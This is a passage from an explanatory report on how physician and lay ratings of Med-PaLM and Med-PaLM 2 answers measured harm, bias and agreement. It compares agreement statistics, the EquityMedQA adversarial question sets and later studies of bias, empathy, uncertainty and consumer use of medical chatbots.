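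The physicians gave different marks most often on the two content axes, but they also gave the most low marks there. They may have been just as divided about which answers were biased, but flagged bias too rarely for the disagreement to affect kappa.

### Why not use Krippendorff's alpha?

Singhal and colleagues rejected Krippendorff's alpha, a common alternative, because some ratings, such as incorrect comprehension, were very rare. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the ratings that raters actually gave, instead of assuming that every category is equally likely. On the bias axis, chance agreement would be about 94.4%, so raters could exceed it by less than 6 percentage points.

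This makes alpha unstable when one category is rare. If two of Med-PaLM 2's answers had each received two of the 12 "bias" marks and eight others had received one each, alpha would be 0.14. If all 12 marks had fallen on different answers, it would be −0.03. Moving two marks out of 420 would change alpha's result from slight agreement to none, while Randolph's kappa would barely change, from 0.90 to 0.89.

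*How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) gives an example that supports the Med-PaLM team's choice. Three imaginary teams each estimate the experience of seven pilots. One team gives almost every pilot the lowest rating and disagrees about only one, yet it scores zero or slightly below on alpha and two similar measures of agreement. A team that disagrees about all seven scores highest, because its ratings are spread more evenly over the scale.

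The same thing happened with real data when eight experts rated how authentic 12 geometry problems were. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 depending on the measure. Quarfoot and Levine recommend two measures that are less sensitive to lopsided ratings. One of them, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, corrects for chance in the same way as Randolph's kappa when the categories have no order.

There is also a good case for accounting for the actual distribution of marks. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) explains that Cohen's kappa, the original version for two raters, discounts the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each category. Two raters whose marks are unrelated should therefore score 0, as they do in an example in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching text. Randolph's kappa can be 0.89 for such raters.

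The choice of agreement measure can reverse a comparison. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners reviewing patients' records agreed with one another about the presence of avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, and with the study team in 69.0% of 335 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.12 among the practitioners and 0.37 between them and the study team, whereas Randolph's kappa, calculated from the agreement rates, would be 0.86 and 0.38.

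Randolph's kappa measures how consistently two reviewers give the same mark, while Cohen's kappa and alpha measure whether they pick out the same cases. Both kinds of measure are useful here, but because harmful answers are rare, it is particularly important in a safety study to check whether physicians pick out the same ones. On incorrect recall, where the reported kappa is clearly better than random marking, a Randolph's kappa of 0.8, which counts as very good agreement, would correspond to an alpha of only about 0.2, which counts as slight. The true value may be higher.

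The team could have avoided most of this difficulty by publishing, for each axis, how many answers received zero, one, two or three low marks. Readers could then have seen how often a second physician shared a colleague's concern.

### When eleven physicians judge the same answer

The 2025 paper includes a pilot study in which many more physicians rated each answer. Singhal and colleagues used 20 questions that had come up while specialists were caring for patients. The specialists had sent them in 2017 and 2018 to a Stanford Medicine consultation service, which analysed anonymised patient records and replied with a report. The researchers started with 100 of these questions and removed those that depended on information an outsider wouldn't have, such as how often Stanford ordered a particular test. Three clinicians with no access to Med-PaLM 2 then chose 20 of the remaining 66.

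A specialist in the relevant field, a generalist physician and Med-PaLM 2 each answered every question. The physicians had no time limit and could use any reference. The model used a procedure that the paper calls chain of retrieval. It drafted an answer, split the draft into claims, searched Google for evidence about them and summarised the documents it found. It then wrote a final answer from the summaries without seeing the draft, which kept it from simply repeating the draft.

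Eleven generalists and one specialist ranked the three answers to each question by usefulness. The raters did not know who had written each answer, and none of them had written any of the answers. The team combined the generalists' rankings for each question by plurality, so the most common choice won even without a majority. The team also calculated how often raters placed one source above another.

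Specialist and generalist raters both preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. When the model's answers were compared with generalists' answers, specialist raters preferred the model's 65% of the time, while generalist raters were about evenly split. Singhal and colleagues suggest that highly specialised raters may be important for telling models and humans apart as models improve.

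The pilot is too small to establish this difference. Because one specialist ranked the answers to each question, 65% means 13 questions out of 20. If specialists had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 26% of the time. The generalists gave 220 rankings, but these also cover only 20 questions.

The raters also judged whether any part of each answer was "so incorrect as to cause patient harm". The table shows how many of the 20 answers from each source counted as harmless.

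| Raters and threshold | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of eleven generalists | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| One specialist | 17 | 19 | 18 |

The sources differ by only a few answers, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that they did not differ substantially in harm. The results are more informative about the raters. To pass the 80% threshold, an answer needed at least nine of the eleven generalists to call it harmless. Twelve of the 60 answers failed, so at least three generalists thought each of those could hurt a patient. According to the paper, a majority of generalists found the answers from all three sources harmless, so the panel was probably divided on many or all of these 12 answers.

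The first study could not have shown this kind of division. If three of eleven physicians consider an answer harmful and a study asks only one of the eleven, it has a 27% chance of recording harm. Such errors may partly cancel out when averaged over many answers, but the rating of any one answer depends heavily on who rated it.

### Harm ratings in hospitals

The Med-PaLM form took its severity levels from the AHRQ scale for hospital incidents, and research on that scale also gives reason to expect disagreement about harm. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013) trained nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists to use the scale and had them all rate the same 400 cases. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51. The raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm.

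Anatchkova and colleagues measured agreement among raters of hospital cases with free-marginal kappa, another name for Randolph's kappa. On the same statistic, agreement among the physicians rating the extent of harm in Med-PaLM 2's answers was above 0.8. The hospital cases ranged from no harm to death, so raters had many opportunities to differ, whereas 93.3% of the ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers were "no harm". The physicians rating Med-PaLM 2's answers were probably not better judges of harm, since they had less information about what would happen to the patient.

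*The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two much larger surveys in which hospital safety managers rated written scenarios. Kappa was 0.51 for the older version of the scale and 0.47 for the newer one. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score. Respondents using the newer version had trouble distinguishing moderate harm from mild or severe harm. Limiting the results to more experienced raters raised kappa only to 0.58. The Med-PaLM 2 preprint lists this paper among its references.

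Merging every level of harm into one category, as the Med-PaLM team did for its headline figures, removes disagreements about severity but not about whether there was any harm at all. In the prison study, for example, the general practitioners often saw harm where the study team saw poor care that had not hurt the patient. A physician reading a poor answer about blood in phlegm has to make a similar distinction.

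Nurses have found the AHRQ scale difficult too. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports a kappa of only 0.21 among Korean nurses and attributes the low agreement partly to a lack of training. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found relatively poor agreement when nurses rated scenarios such as medication errors. The Korean study used Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for the distribution of marks, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the Med-PaLM 2 results.

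Adding raters can compensate for much of this disagreement. Anatchkova and colleagues estimated that the reliability of the average rating would reach 0.85 with more than two raters per case. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had thirty physicians review 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital and judge whether medical care had caused the outcome. Three out of three reviewers had to say it had for there to be a 95% chance that this was true.

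Experts can also disagree widely about a chatbot's answers. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* tested a medication chatbot with a similar name, Med-Pal. Across 3,757 expert gradings, Fleiss' kappa was 0.111. Only about half of the chatbot's answers earned the top mark for both safety and accuracy, so the low kappa is probably not just a result of nearly all marks being the same.

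### The missing validation

In both versions of the second paper, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their form is "not a formally validated qualitative instrument", but add that agreement between raters was high. High agreement is weak reassurance on most axes, because random marking could have produced equally high values. In the first study, they had recommended testing future versions of the form for test–retest reliability, dimensionality and validity.

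A test–retest study, in which the same physicians rate the same answers again after a few weeks, would show whether they disagree because they hold different views or because each physician's ratings vary from day to day. Clearer instructions might reduce disagreement about what the questions mean. Averaging several ratings would be more useful for day-to-day variation.

The Med-PaLM form has twelve axes but may measure fewer than twelve separate qualities, because the questions about incorrect recall and inappropriate content overlap. If physicians nearly always mark the two alike, they are effectively one axis, and a single mistake counts against an answer twice. Researchers usually test for this by checking which ratings rise and fall together. That would take far more low marks than the second study collected on Med-PaLM 2's answers to the 140 questions. Raters reported bias in only about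 12 of 420 ratings and incorrect comprehension in about six.

Agreement among raters cannot establish validity, meaning that the ratings measure what they are supposed to. If three physicians all forgot that listeria is especially dangerous in pregnancy, they would agree perfectly that an answer omitting this had no missing content. A stronger test of the harm ratings would be to give people the answers and check whether those who read answers rated harmful made worse decisions, such as staying at home when they needed a doctor.

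Researchers still use the form. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors in Rwanda used an adapted version to evaluate 506 answers written by clinicians and language models. They earned about US$9.17 for each answer they evaluated. At that rate, having three physicians rate each of 140 answers would cost about US$3,900, so cost need not prevent a similar study from measuring agreement.

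## How much bias could the bias question detect?

In the first study, physicians reported bias in 0.8% of Med-PaLM's answers. In the second, physicians reported it in 2.9% of ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the same 140 questions. These low rates are weak evidence that the models were unbiased, because the raters were checking for only one kind of bias, in answers to questions that seldom mentioned who the patient was. Many of the same researchers later looked for more kinds of bias, using more kinds of rater, and found rates as high as 43%. It is unclear how much of that increase is bias that the first physicians missed.

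### Why the rates were close to zero

A neutral question such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" usually gets a general answer, so a physician had to think of a group of patients for whom that answer would be inapplicable or inaccurate in order to report bias. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that most of the questions were neutral. They describe the bias rating as a limited first approach within a pilot that "does not serve as a comprehensive assessment of potential harms, fairness or equity".

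The wording of the bias question also excludes several kinds of harm. It covers information that an answer contains, so omitting something that matters to one group may not count. Neither answer about untreated listeria mentioned pregnancy, but the illustrative rater marked only the physician's answer as biased, because its reassurance was misleading.

An answer can also leave a false premise uncorrected. Suppose someone asks why Black patients feel less pain, which is a myth. A reply that explains how nerves carry pain signals could be accurate for everyone without correcting the myth. Stereotyped wording can also pass the bias question if the medical facts around it are right.

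Bias is hardest to detect when a model gives a detailed reply to one person and a vague reply to another who differs only in ethnicity or income. Both replies may be accurate, and a physician who sees only one cannot compare them.

The consensus axis may not detect these problems either. Singhal and colleagues point out that discrimination often influences medical consensus, and that there may be no consensus on matters that affect only a small or less powerful group.

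### Questions written to provoke bad answers

For the second study, the team wrote two sets of adversarial questions. The general set has 58 questions on subjects such as drug use, suicide and medical misinformation. The other has 182 on health equity, which means the absence of unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups. Many of these contain typing errors or a false or offensive premise, and some are barely questions. One reads "how can i learn to detect breast cancer in gay men".

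The table, based on figures from Singhal and colleagues, gives the percentage of ratings in the best category for the two sets combined. The "change" columns show the difference in percentage points from the same model's results on the 140 ordinary questions.

| Best category | Med-PaLM 2 | Change | Med-PaLM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with consensus | 76.9 | −14.8 | 58.5 | −34.4 |
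| No harm | 78.6 | −14.7 | 61.9 | −32.4 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 90.6 | −4.9 | 79.4 | −18.5 |
| Correct comprehension | 94.9 | −3.4 | 87.1 | −6.5 |
| Correct recall | 96.9 | −0.2 | 82.7 | −10.9 |
| Correct reasoning | 95.9 | −1.5 | 81.1 | −10.3 |
| No incorrect comprehension | 94.7 | −3.9 | 85.5 | −8.8 |
| No incorrect recall | 85.7 | −7.6 | 70.9 | −12.0 |
| No incorrect reasoning | 96.1 | −0.1 | 79.8 | −8.8 |
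| No inaccurate or irrelevant information | 84.7 | −5.3 | 65.1 | −16.3 |
| No missing content | 80.8 | −7.3 | 61.4 | −23.6 |
| No bias | 96.4 | −0.7 | 87.1 | −12.2 |

Ratings for consensus and harm worsened most. Med-PaLM had looked level with physicians on both for ordinary questions, but on these questions physicians saw possible harm in 38% of their ratings of its answers. For Med-PaLM 2 the figure was 21%, about three times its rate on ordinary questions.

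Med-PaLM 2's bias score barely changed, even though the team had written most of these questions to expose bias. On the health-equity set alone, physicians reported bias in 4.2% of ratings and possible harm in 23.6%. So in at least 19% of ratings, a physician thought the answer could hurt someone but saw no bias. Some of that possible harm will have been unrelated to the patient's group. The bias question did detect something, since reports of bias in Med-PaLM's answers rose from 0.7% to 12.9%.

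Med-PaLM 2 did better than Med-PaLM on all twelve axes (p < 0.001), and on all nine axes when physicians compared the two models' answers side by side. Its answers were much longer, with a median of 964 characters compared with 518 for Med-PaLM. The published results on these provocative questions cover only the two models, so they don't show how well physicians would have answered them.

The number of health-equity ratings is uncertain. Four raters per answer would give 728 per model, or about 76% of all the ratings, but the combined percentages fit a share of about 60%. Those percentages and the widths of the intervals both suggest about 356 health-equity ratings per model. The gaps between the models are wide enough that this difference doesn't matter much. In the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues call the adversarial test "relatively limited in scope" and warn against treating it as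 a full assessment of safety, bias or equity.

### Six kinds of bias instead of one

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, examined Med-PaLM 2 far more closely. Both lead authors had worked on the Med-PaLM papers. The team listed six kinds of bias, drawing on nine US experts on technology and equity, a focus group of five physicians, and a review of Med-PaLM 2's failed answers. The examples below are shortened from theirs. The last column adds this report's judgement about the original question.

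| Kind of bias | Example | Does the original question cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joints says that young people are not at risk | Yes |
| Leaves out some groups' experiences | An answer about incontinence discusses only women who have given birth | Perhaps |
| Stereotyped language | An answer about unmedicated birth uses a stock phrase for women of one group | No |
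| Omits social causes of inequality | An answer says that a group tends to get cancer diagnoses late, but not that its members have less access to care | No |
| Accepts a biased premise | An answer about heart disease repeats a slur from the question | Only if it also gives false information |
| Could withhold help from some groups | A model gives one group worse information about malaria | Not from one answer alone |

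The researchers based three forms on this list. On the independent form, a rater marks one answer as having significant, minor or no bias, and ticks the kinds that apply. On the pairwise form, the rater picks the more biased of two answers to the same question, or marks them as tied.

The counterfactual form shows the rater two questions that differ only in a detail about the patient, such as race, gender or location, with the model's answer to each. The rater first decides whether the ideal answers would differ, then describes how the actual answers differ, and finally judges whether the pair shows bias. Without the first step, a rater might penalise a model for correctly giving a man and a woman different advice about breast cancer.

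The form's description of bias greatly affected how often physicians reported it. In a pilot, Pfohl and colleagues had three physicians apply an early version of the form to Med-PaLM 2's answers to 240 questions, 140 ordinary ones and 100 from the health-equity set. At least one physician reported bias in 121 answers, about half. With the final version, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings on the same 240 questions, so fewer than a quarter of the answers can have received any report of bias.

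### The EquityMedQA questions

Pfohl and colleagues also published seven sets of adversarial questions, 4,619 items in all, under the name EquityMedQA. Two of the sets have "red teaming" in their names, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

| Set | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended Medical Adversarial Queries | 182 | The health-equity questions from the Med-PaLM 2 study |
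| Equity in Health AI | 300 | Well-meant questions about US health care that could draw a biased answer |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, manual | 150 | Questions that people wrote after studying Med-PaLM 2's failures |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, model-written | 3,558 | Variations on failed questions, written by Med-PaLM 2 (raters judged answers to 661) |
| Tropical and Infectious Diseases | 106 | Questions about patients with diseases such as malaria |
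| Counterfactual Context, manual | 123 pairs | Hand-written pairs that differ in one detail about the patient |
| Counterfactual Context, model-written | 200 pairs | Similar pairs, written by Med-PaLM 2 |

The researchers developed the two red-teaming sets from the 121 answers that physicians had flagged in the pilot. The sets are useful for finding weaknesses in Med-PaLM 2, but using them to compare it with another model would be unfair to Med-PaLM 2, because the researchers started with questions it had failed.

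Health equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the provocative questions in EquityMedQA, compared with 3.0% of its answers to 1,061 ordinary questions, nearly the same set as MultiMedQA 1066. Both figures might have been higher in normal use, because the team's prompt told the model not to show bias based on race, gender or location.

### Who reports bias?

Three groups rated the answers. The first was eleven physicians from the same pool as in the Med-PaLM studies. The second was nine health equity experts who worked in fields such as epidemiology and social work, five of whom also had medical training. The third was 262 US consumers with no training in medicine or health equity, who each rated three answers. All three groups rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to the mixed set of 240 questions.

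| Raters | Ratings that reported bias (%) | Answers that most raters called biased (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Health equity experts | 22.0 | 8.0 |
| Consumers | 42.9 | 21.0 |

The earlier results imply that physicians using the original question would have reported bias in about 3.4% of ratings on this mix, so the new form seems to have more than doubled the rate. Pfohl and colleagues caution that their raters, who judged only bias, may have reported an answer as biased when it was merely poor, whereas the original form had eleven other places to record a fault. The answers may also have differed, since the Med-PaLM 2 study used a different prompt for each set of ordinary questions.

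The improvement is harder to see on ordinary questions. The equity experts' 3.0% is almost the same as the 2.9% that physicians had reported with the original question. When physicians compared Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM, they chose one answer as more biased in 5.5% of pairs with the original wording and 4.0% with the new pairwise form. Equity experts chose one in 21.3% of pairs, nearly always Med-PaLM's. In that comparison, changing the raters made far more difference than changing the wording.

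Equity experts did not always report more bias than physicians. Across EquityMedQA, physicians reported slightly more (14.1% against 12.6%), and they also reported more on the ordinary questions. The experts' own figures are hard to reconcile. If they had flagged 3% of the ordinary answers in the mixed set, they would have needed to flag almost half of the adversarial ones to reach 22%. Different experts may have supplied most of the ratings for different sets, since one rated 2,783 items and another only 39.

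Among consumers, reports of bias varied most with age. Raters aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and those aged 65 or over in 22%. Black participants reported it more often than white participants (59% against 37%), and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may bring a wider range of experience, or may report bias to be safe when they lack the expertise to judge. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the 43%, because more than half of the questions were ordinary.

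Within each group, raters seldom agreed about which answers were biased. Krippendorff's alpha, which is close to 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.09 for physicians, 0.12 for equity experts and 0.02 for consumers. Randolph's kappa was 0.40 for equity experts and 0.74 for physicians. Because physicians rarely reported bias, random marking at the same rate would have given a kappa of 0.71, nearly as high as theirs. The kappa for consumers, 0.52, is hard to reconcile with their alpha, since the two measures are nearly equal when ratings split almost evenly. With agreement this low, one person's report of bias does not reliably show whether an answer is biased.

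### Known errors that raters missed

There is no answer key for bias. As a partial substitute, Pfohl and colleagues took nine questions that Omiye and colleagues had used in 2023 to test models for debunked beliefs about race. Five physicians and five equity experts judged each of Med-PaLM 2's answers.

When asked about skin thickness, Med-PaLM 2 repeated one of these misconceptions, that Black skin tends to be thicker than white skin. Only one physician and one equity expert reported bias in the answer. The older Med-PaLM had answered that skin thickness is unrelated to skin colour, but when the five equity experts compared the two answers, two preferred Med-PaLM 2's and only one preferred Med-PaLM's.

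Med-PaLM 2 also recommended formulas for kidney function that adjust the result if the patient is Black, although newer, recommended formulas leave race out. Most raters reported no bias in this case. At most three of the five raters in a group reported bias on any of the nine questions.

The original bias question covers errors like these, because the information is inaccurate for a particular group. Raters missed them because they didn't know the facts or didn't notice the mistake. Physicians spent a median of 1.09 minutes on each item across the study, and one rated 3,006 items. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their method may still under-report bias, and mention fatigue and the breadth of the form as possible reasons. A checklist of known misconceptions would probably have helped these raters more than a longer definition of bias.

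### Changing only the patient

In the *Nature* paper, Singhal and colleagues had already suggested testing whether a model's output changes when only the patient's demographic details change. On the hand-written counterfactual pairs, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and equity experts in 18.3%. But the raters often disagreed about the first step, whether the ideal answers should differ (alpha was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts). This meant they were unlikely to agree on whether a difference between the model's answers was bias.

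Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases in which the patient's group should make no difference and comparing the model's decisions directly. Young and Matthews did this with 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The models rated patients' pain and decided on opioid treatment in cases that were identical except for the patient's race and sex, which the text stated or implied through a name. In the larger of their two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

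The result is more certain for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale, but the smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The models filled in a fixed format instead of writing to a patient, so the study doesn't test for stereotyped wording or missing explanations.

Young and Matthews stress that a model may change its answer when someone runs the same prompt twice. They cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats. A researcher who changes a patient's race and sees 10% of decisions change therefore needs to know how many would have changed anyway.

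Other tasks have produced less reassuring results. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations differed by patients' race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification.

Models can also write differently for different patients. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) asked language models the same medical questions on behalf of simulated patients who varied in sex, age and ethnicity. The advice for Indigenous and intersex patients was more complex and harder to read. The study was exploratory and compared features of the text rather than its effect on patients. An answer can be harder to read and still be accurate, so the original bias question would not detect this difference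 even if a physician saw both answers.

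## What else do the axes fail to capture?

None of the twelve physician axes measured whether an answer was clear, kind or open about what the model didn't know. Researchers could add axes for these qualities, and some have since done so. But even with more axes, rating a single written answer can't show what the model would have learned by asking a question first, or what people do after reading the answer. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%.

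### What other evaluations measure

In *Nature*, Singhal and colleagues write that their axes "were not exhaustive and were subjective in nature". Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, agreed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study presenting Med-PaLM*, released at the same time as the paper in July 2023. But she called the rating scheme the study's most significant contribution and said it was much more thorough than similar earlier work.

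In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated medical language models. They sorted what those studies measured into 17 dimensions, which form the basis of a framework they call QUEST. Several dimensions, such as accuracy, comprehensiveness, reasoning, bias and harm, closely match Med-PaLM's axes. The table lists five that match less closely or not at all.

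| QUEST dimension | What it measures | Nearest Med-PaLM question |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Whether the answer reflects the latest knowledge | Scientific consensus |
| Consistency | Whether similar questions get equally good answers | None |
| Usefulness | Whether the user could act on the answer | Lay helpfulness |
| Clarity | Whether the answer is easy to understand | None |
| Empathy | Whether the answer responds to the user's emotions | None |

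Later studies have also left out some of these dimensions. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, which tested chatbots on weight-loss surgery, compares its design with QUEST. It acknowledges that it did not evaluate readability, clarity or communication style, and that it considered harm only indirectly, through correctness.

### Uncertainty

An answer can mislead by stating a doubtful claim as firmly as a well-established one. Readers rely on how sure a model sounds. One participant in the Oxford trial justified a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Medical training doesn't fully prevent this kind of trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made decisions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or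 citations were wrong. They became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

In the SMC's collection of reactions, Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning, said that a human doctor is likely to know when they are unsure, and that language models did not yet have this ability. An experiment in the same *Nature* paper suggests he was only partly right. Singhal and colleagues had Flan-PaLM answer each exam question 41 times and measured its confidence by how many answers matched. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with Flan-PaLM's best overall score of 67.6%. Agreement among repeated answers therefore helped show which questions the model was likely to get wrong, but someone reading a single answer would not see this. The paper lists communicating uncertainty to users among the abilities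 models still needed.

A rating form can include an axis for whether an answer recognises uncertainty. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a form that has this as one of its ten domains. On health questions from Reddit, more than 90% of the ratings in that domain were favourable for Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, compared with fewer than 90% for GPT-5's.

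An axis that records whether an answer expresses doubt doesn't measure whether it expresses the right amount. A model that ended every reply with "but I can't be certain" might score well without being more helpful. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Checking this requires many claims that have stated confidence levels and are known to be true or false, but the consumer questions in MultiMedQA had no answer key.

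### Empathy

In the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues say that empathy is also likely to matter. They cite a 2023 study in which Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 195 patient questions on Reddit. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated its replies higher for quality and empathy. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date. The physicians were also replying to strangers on a public forum, so the result is weak evidence of how they treat their own patients.

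*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants and got the same result. The chatbot's replies contained more validation and more praise for seeking help, and seemed less hurried. But participants also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the real author was, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies they believed were a physician's. An empathy axis would therefore need blind raters, which the Med-PaLM studies already had.

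A rating of tone would need to be separate from the rating of correctness, since a warm tone could make a false statement more persuasive. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the share of responses with factual errors was three to eight times higher for ChatGPT than for physicians.

The axes leave out empathy. The best defence of this is that most of the Med-PaLM questions are search suggestions, such as "Does stress cause nosebleed?", and contain little emotion to respond to. An empathy axis would be more useful for messages in which people describe their own illness. It can still distinguish fairly recent models, since raters in the OMNI study were significantly more critical of GPT-5's empathy than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

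### Can readers understand the answer and act on it?

Lay raters judged how helpful an answer was, but nobody checked whether they had understood it. In *Nature*, Singhal and colleagues suggest testing whether ratings of usefulness and harm depend on how easy an answer is to understand and to act on.

There was already a validated tool for judging understandability and actionability, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). It comes from the same US agency as the harm scale the team borrowed. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability. Each item is a statement, for example that the text uses everyday language or breaks an action into manageable steps, and the score is the percentage of applicable items the rater agrees with. Tam and colleagues include this version among the tools researchers have used to measure usefulness.

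These specific items could expose faults that a general question about helpfulness might miss. For example, someone who reads Med-PaLM's advice to see a doctor about persistent night sweats still has to decide how many nights count as persistent.

PEMAT scores are a rater's opinion of a text. Researchers have to question readers afterwards to find out whether they understood an answer. WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study* reports that Apple plans to examine how well users understand its health app's answers. The only methods the report mentions are users' own ratings and occasional surveys, and people who misunderstand an answer may well say it was clear.

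### Which consensus?

Medical consensus changes, and a model may repeat what was accepted when its training text was written. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they did not often see it in Med-PaLM. Cohn thought it would be hard to keep models up to date because training them takes so much time and money.

The ratings also go out of date. A physician who marked an answer as aligned with scientific consensus in 2022 was comparing it with the guidelines of 2022, so the published 92.6% may not hold for the same answers today. A separate axis for whether an answer is up to date would help a little, but it would help more if raters recorded which guideline they used and its date, because later researchers could then tell which ratings to repeat.

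Consensus also differs between countries. The first study's physicians worked in the US, the UK and India, and the form didn't specify whose guidelines to apply. Even simple advice can depend on location. In the Oxford trial, whose participants all lived in the UK, a model recommended calling "Triple Zero", Australia's emergency number. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Lagos, rated "contextualization" separately from accuracy.

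The form's "no consensus" option allows for disagreement among scientists, but not between scientists and officials. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder put 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects to a US government chatbot and found that it got some wrong. If official advice differs from what most specialists believe, raters need to know which to use as the standard. Readers may not accept either standard. According to TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, the share of US adults who trust advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 75% in 2022 to about 50% in 2025.

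### Asking before answering

If someone asks "Is blood in phlegm serious?", a good doctor might reply by asking how much blood there is, how long it has been there and whether the person smokes. If the model replied the same way, a physician using the Med-PaLM form would find no recalled fact and a lot of missing content, and a lay rater would probably not call the reply helpful.

Singhal and colleagues accept that a question may sometimes be the better reply, but they note in the 2025 paper that they did not evaluate conversations with more than one turn. James Davenport, a professor of information technology, had already raised a broader objection in the Science Media Centre reactions, writing that "practicing medicine does not consist of answering medical questions".

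People often leave out information that a model needs. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT incomplete descriptions, like those people write when trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the response correct in only 31% of 94 cases.

A chatbot that asks questions can recover some of the missing information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. In one version, the user led the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and two let the model choose its own.

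The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one participants had received from their own clinician. Accuracy averaged about 28% higher in the four versions that drew out more information. It was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose the questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnoses were self-reported, and Google was testing its own system, but random assignment makes the comparison between versions fairly strong.

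With a new axis, raters could credit a model for asking a sensible question, but they could not measure how much the question helped, because that depends on what the user replies and how the model's advice then changes.

### Faults that appear only when answers are compared

A model may give good advice to one person and bad advice to another who describes the same problem slightly differently. In the Oxford trial, two people sent GPT-4o very similar messages about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of the exchange. The chatbot suggested that one person might have a migraine and should rest in a dark, quiet room, but told the other to go to the emergency room. A physician would have had to see both replies to notice the problem, as with some kinds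 of bias.

Advertising can also influence answers without making any of them look wrong. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes an experiment on 12 models with 33 medical scenarios. When a labelled drug advertisement appeared just before the case, the models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time, compared with 35% without it. The advertisements did not make the models recommend treatments that lacked evidence more often. Most of the affected answers could therefore have earned top marks on all twelve axes, and the researchers could detect the influence only by comparing answers given with and without the advertisement.

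### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people make better decisions about their health. They posted a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

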